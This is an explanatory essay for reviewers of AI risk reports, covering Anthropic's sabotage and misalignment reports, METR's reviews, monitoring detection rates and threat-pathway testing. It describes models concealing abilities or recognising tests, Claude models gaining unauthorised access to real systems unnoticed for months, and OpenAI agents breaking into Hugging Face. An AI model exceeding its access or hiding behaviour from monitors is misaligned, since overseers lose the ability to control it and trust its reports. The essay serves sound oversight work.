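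The first claim is therefore a shared cause, and a reviewer should spend more time on it than on all the pathway-by-pathway arguments. Much of the evidence for it comes from tests in which models were bad at concealing their reasoning and actions, but a model that was good at concealment might have hidden that ability during the tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

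Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but rejects the claim that pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If such misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, it has already got past the company's tests, so it would probably get past monitoring too.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 200 misaligned models, of which 180 are clumsy and 20 are good at hiding. Tests before release catch 95% of the clumsy models and 20% of the good hiders, and monitoring after release has the same success rates. Monitoring would catch 87.5% of all 200 models. But only 9 clumsy models and 16 good hiders get through the tests, and monitoring catches just 47% of those 25. Anthropic's wording makes some allowance for this, with "somewhat likely" for this kind of misalignment and "likely" for the others. A reviewer would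 want to know whether that difference is big enough.

A reviewer should also ask how monitoring misses are distributed when a safety argument relies on catching repeated attempts. For most threats that it could reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would need to try several times, that monitors would watch many of the attempts, and that staff would detect at least one and then deal with the problem. Suppose monitors catch 20% of harmful attempts on average. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being caught, a model that tries ten times has an 89% chance of being caught at least once. If monitors instead always catch a fifth of the kinds of attempt and never catch the rest, ten attempts of one kind are no more likely to be caught than a single one, and the chance stays at 20%.

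### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company argues that it thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that these eight pathways cover the ways it could think of, and that for each pathway it has reason to expect either that the model won't take it or that staff will step in before it ends in catastrophe.

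Mowshowitz calls the list useful and even necessary, but not sufficient for the purpose Anthropic gives it. If a developer lists eight pathways and explains how it has dealt with each, its success with those eight is weak evidence that it has dealt with a ninth. Machine-learning researchers keep back some examples during training, called a "held-out test set", so that they can measure performance on something new. Similarly, a developer's eight pathways would be fair evidence about unlisted ones only if nobody had designed protections with those eight in mind.

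A better defence for Anthropic than its claim about threat modelling is that some of its evidence doesn't depend on the list of pathways. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without giving itself away, that rules out every pathway that needs such a plan, including those nobody has thought of. The pilot relied on general arguments like this first, then went through individual pathways because the general arguments were judged insufficient on their own. These arguments also don't cover pathways that need no concealment, and Mowshowitz thinks such pathways exist.

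The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provided some evidence for that view. The break-in at Hugging Face was intentional, but Mowshowitz saw mostly incidental damage in the surrounding events. Agents pursuing other goals caused that damage, which included corruption of OpenAI's own training process. Mowshowitz calls several of Anthropic's pathways "cartoonish" by comparison because they require a model to behave like a villain.

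The scope of the reports, by contrast, has narrowed. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August version covers misalignment but excludes honest mistakes. A narrower subject is easier to analyse, but someone then has to assess those mistakes separately, just as the hospital leaves nurses' measuring errors to another assessment.

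Two software failures show why honest mistakes deserve that attention. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Neither case involved hostile intent or concealment. People noticed the problems almost at once but could not respond fast enough to prevent the damage.

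These failures contradict two assumptions an assessor might make about every disaster: that its cause must stay hidden, and that detection leads to mitigation. They were far smaller than the catastrophes in Anthropic's reports, so they don't prove that either assumption fails at that scale. Anthropic also treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, which partly answers the point about speed. But reviewers can test any pathway with little effort by looking for a real harm that happened without a supposedly essential step.

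An outside team can put Mowshowitz's idea of a held-out test into practice. The team draws up its own pathways without seeing the developer's list, and the developer freezes its protections. The two sides then check how many of the team's pathways the protections would stop. If the team draws up ten and the protections would stop them all, the true share stopped among pathways of that kind is probably above 74% (at 95% confidence, if the ten are a fair sample). That is a modest result for a good deal of work, but it provides evidence about unlisted pathways, which a longer explanation of the eight listed ones would not.

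Anthropic has done something like this for one barrier. A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took this as good news and then changed their mind. Finding several weaknesses the company had missed suggests that another search would find more.

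### What METR's reviews found

METR has also reviewed the reports themselves, starting with the pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with reviews by METR and an internal team. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant its conclusion to apply to future models within a stated scope. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, already fell outside that scope when the report came out. Both had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested.

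Anthropic wrote a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR published a review of each version, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and expected the public report to be changed to match the revision. In both reviews, METR found that the report presented its evidence clearly on the whole but would be improved by more analysis in places.

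METR was harsher about another part of the February risk report, which argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low in every field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. This review also had two rounds, an original and an update that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The finding of inadequate support is in the update.

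METR's verdict means that a reader had no good reason to rely on the "very low" rating. It doesn't imply that the risk was high, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is weak. For someone choosing safeguards, an unsupported low rating is a reason to gather evidence before moving money elsewhere.

In November, METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic believed that AI was accelerating its work by less than that.

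This matters even though both sides call the present risk low, because Anthropic plans to complete several protections by the time its models reach the threshold. These include much stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and internal testers who find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Mowshowitz judges that the company was not close to finishing all of these protections, so if METR's suspicion is right, they were late.

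A reviewer would struggle to settle the question from the report's other measurements. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether models can find the root causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would mean a model could replace its research staff, but neither figure measures how fast research is going. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable, though he worried that developers will tend to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

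The terms of a review affect how far readers can rely on it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data as well as the report. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. Access to data matters because reviewers who see only the argument can find contradictions in it but can't find out that a premise is false.

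### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Assessors can test an expert reviewer before relying on their review by planting false estimates among the genuine ones. The expert who reviewed Murray and colleagues' cyberattack model caught all three estimates they had falsified, but someone who catches only 37% of false estimates would still catch all three about one time in twenty. A fuller test would plant errors of different sizes, since a person who notices a tenfold error may overlook a doubling. It would also count objections to the genuine estimates, because an expert who objects to everything will catch every false one. Even this fuller test can't detect a mistake that the reviewer and the assessors both believe.

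Another check is whether the ranking survives when the inputs vary. With the ranges that the hospital's assessors already have, the pathways look like this:

| Pathway | Best guess (wrong doses per million orders) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model errs | 5 | 2.5 | 37 |
| B: the record is wrong | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| C: the link alters the order | 3 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

Pathway B ranks first on the best guesses, but A can overtake it if overloaded staff weaken both checks and the model errs more than expected. C cannot overtake B. The claim that wrong records are the biggest problem is therefore sensitive to these estimates, but the new pharmacy check remains the best use of the $500,000 throughout these ranges. The reviewer should test the ranking of the options, since the board will act on it.

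A reviewer can't do this calculation with likelihoods stated in words, but can do a rough version by changing one claim and checking what else has to change. Swapping "unlikely" for "quite possible" in Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities would undermine much of the argument, but the same swap in the claim about engineered misalignment would raise only one term.

Assessors can also check their estimate against a second model built in a different way. The hospital got its total of 35 per million by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A second model could start from the number of patients treated. Suppose 12 patients a year need treatment for a wrong dose from the assistant's 200,000 orders, and doctors think a third of seriously wrong doses lead to treatment. That implies 36 seriously wrong doses, or 180 per million orders, about five times the first estimate. The assessors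 would then have to look for a missing pathway, a shared cause or an error in the doctors' estimate.

Agreement between two models supports their estimates only if the models could have disagreed. If both use the same figure for how often pharmacists miss errors, both will be wrong when that figure is wrong. Professional teams assessing the same chemical plant have produced risk estimates that differed by factors of thousands, so close agreement between two AI risk models should prompt a reviewer to check what data or assumptions they share.

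Backtesting one step is often the most informative check, and the hospital can do it without waiting for a patient to receive a wrong dose. Suppose the hospital predicts that 50,000 orders will include 50 drafts with model errors and that clinicians will approve 5 of them. If an audit finds that they approved 12, either one of the two predicted rates is too low or the result is a chance event that would happen about once in 180 quarters.

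Anthropic's reports rely heavily on the step "we would notice", and events in 2026 tested something close to it. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that the earliest case then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

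Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

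Staff therefore noticed none of the four cases when they happened. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because the monitoring that the August report relies on is mainly for the company's internal use of its models, and all four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they weren't independent. Four independent misses would be hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 53%. The record does show that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed in the company's own logs for months, which is a good reason to ask for evidence about detection on every type of activity that the claim covers.

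The wide search is more reassuring because it re-examined a huge number of transcripts. In its last stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged, so the search could still have missed problems that Claude doesn't recognise.

A developer can directly measure how well its monitors detect bad behaviour by testing them on examples of it. Anthropic does this, and in Mowshowitz's reading the first stage of its monitoring performs well. The second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true ones. Since an alarm can only prevent harm if someone sees it, a risk estimate should use the detection rate after the last filter and the last human reviewer.

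### Questions for a reviewer

Most of these questions take only minutes to ask, and a developer who has done the work should be able to answer them quickly.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Has the definition of the harm changed since the last assessment? | Something that used to count has dropped out, and no other assessment has picked it up |
| Who listed the pathways? | Only the people who built the protections did |
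| How did the assessors allow for unlisted pathways? | They set the allowance to zero, or argue only that they thought hard |
| Does each probability assume that the earlier steps have happened? | Monitoring gets the same success rate against problems that have already passed the tests |
| Which claim would bring down most of the others if it were false? | The evidence for it comes from tests that would mislead if it were false |
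| Which steps have already had a chance to fail? | Outsiders or later searches found the failures first |
| Does the preferred safeguard stay the same across the plausible ranges? | Nobody has tried, or the ratings are words that nobody can vary |
| What finding would have raised the rating or triggered action? | Nobody can name one, or the threshold moved as the models approached it |
| What could outside reviewers see and publish? | They saw only the finished argument, or the developer could remove passages without anyone knowing |
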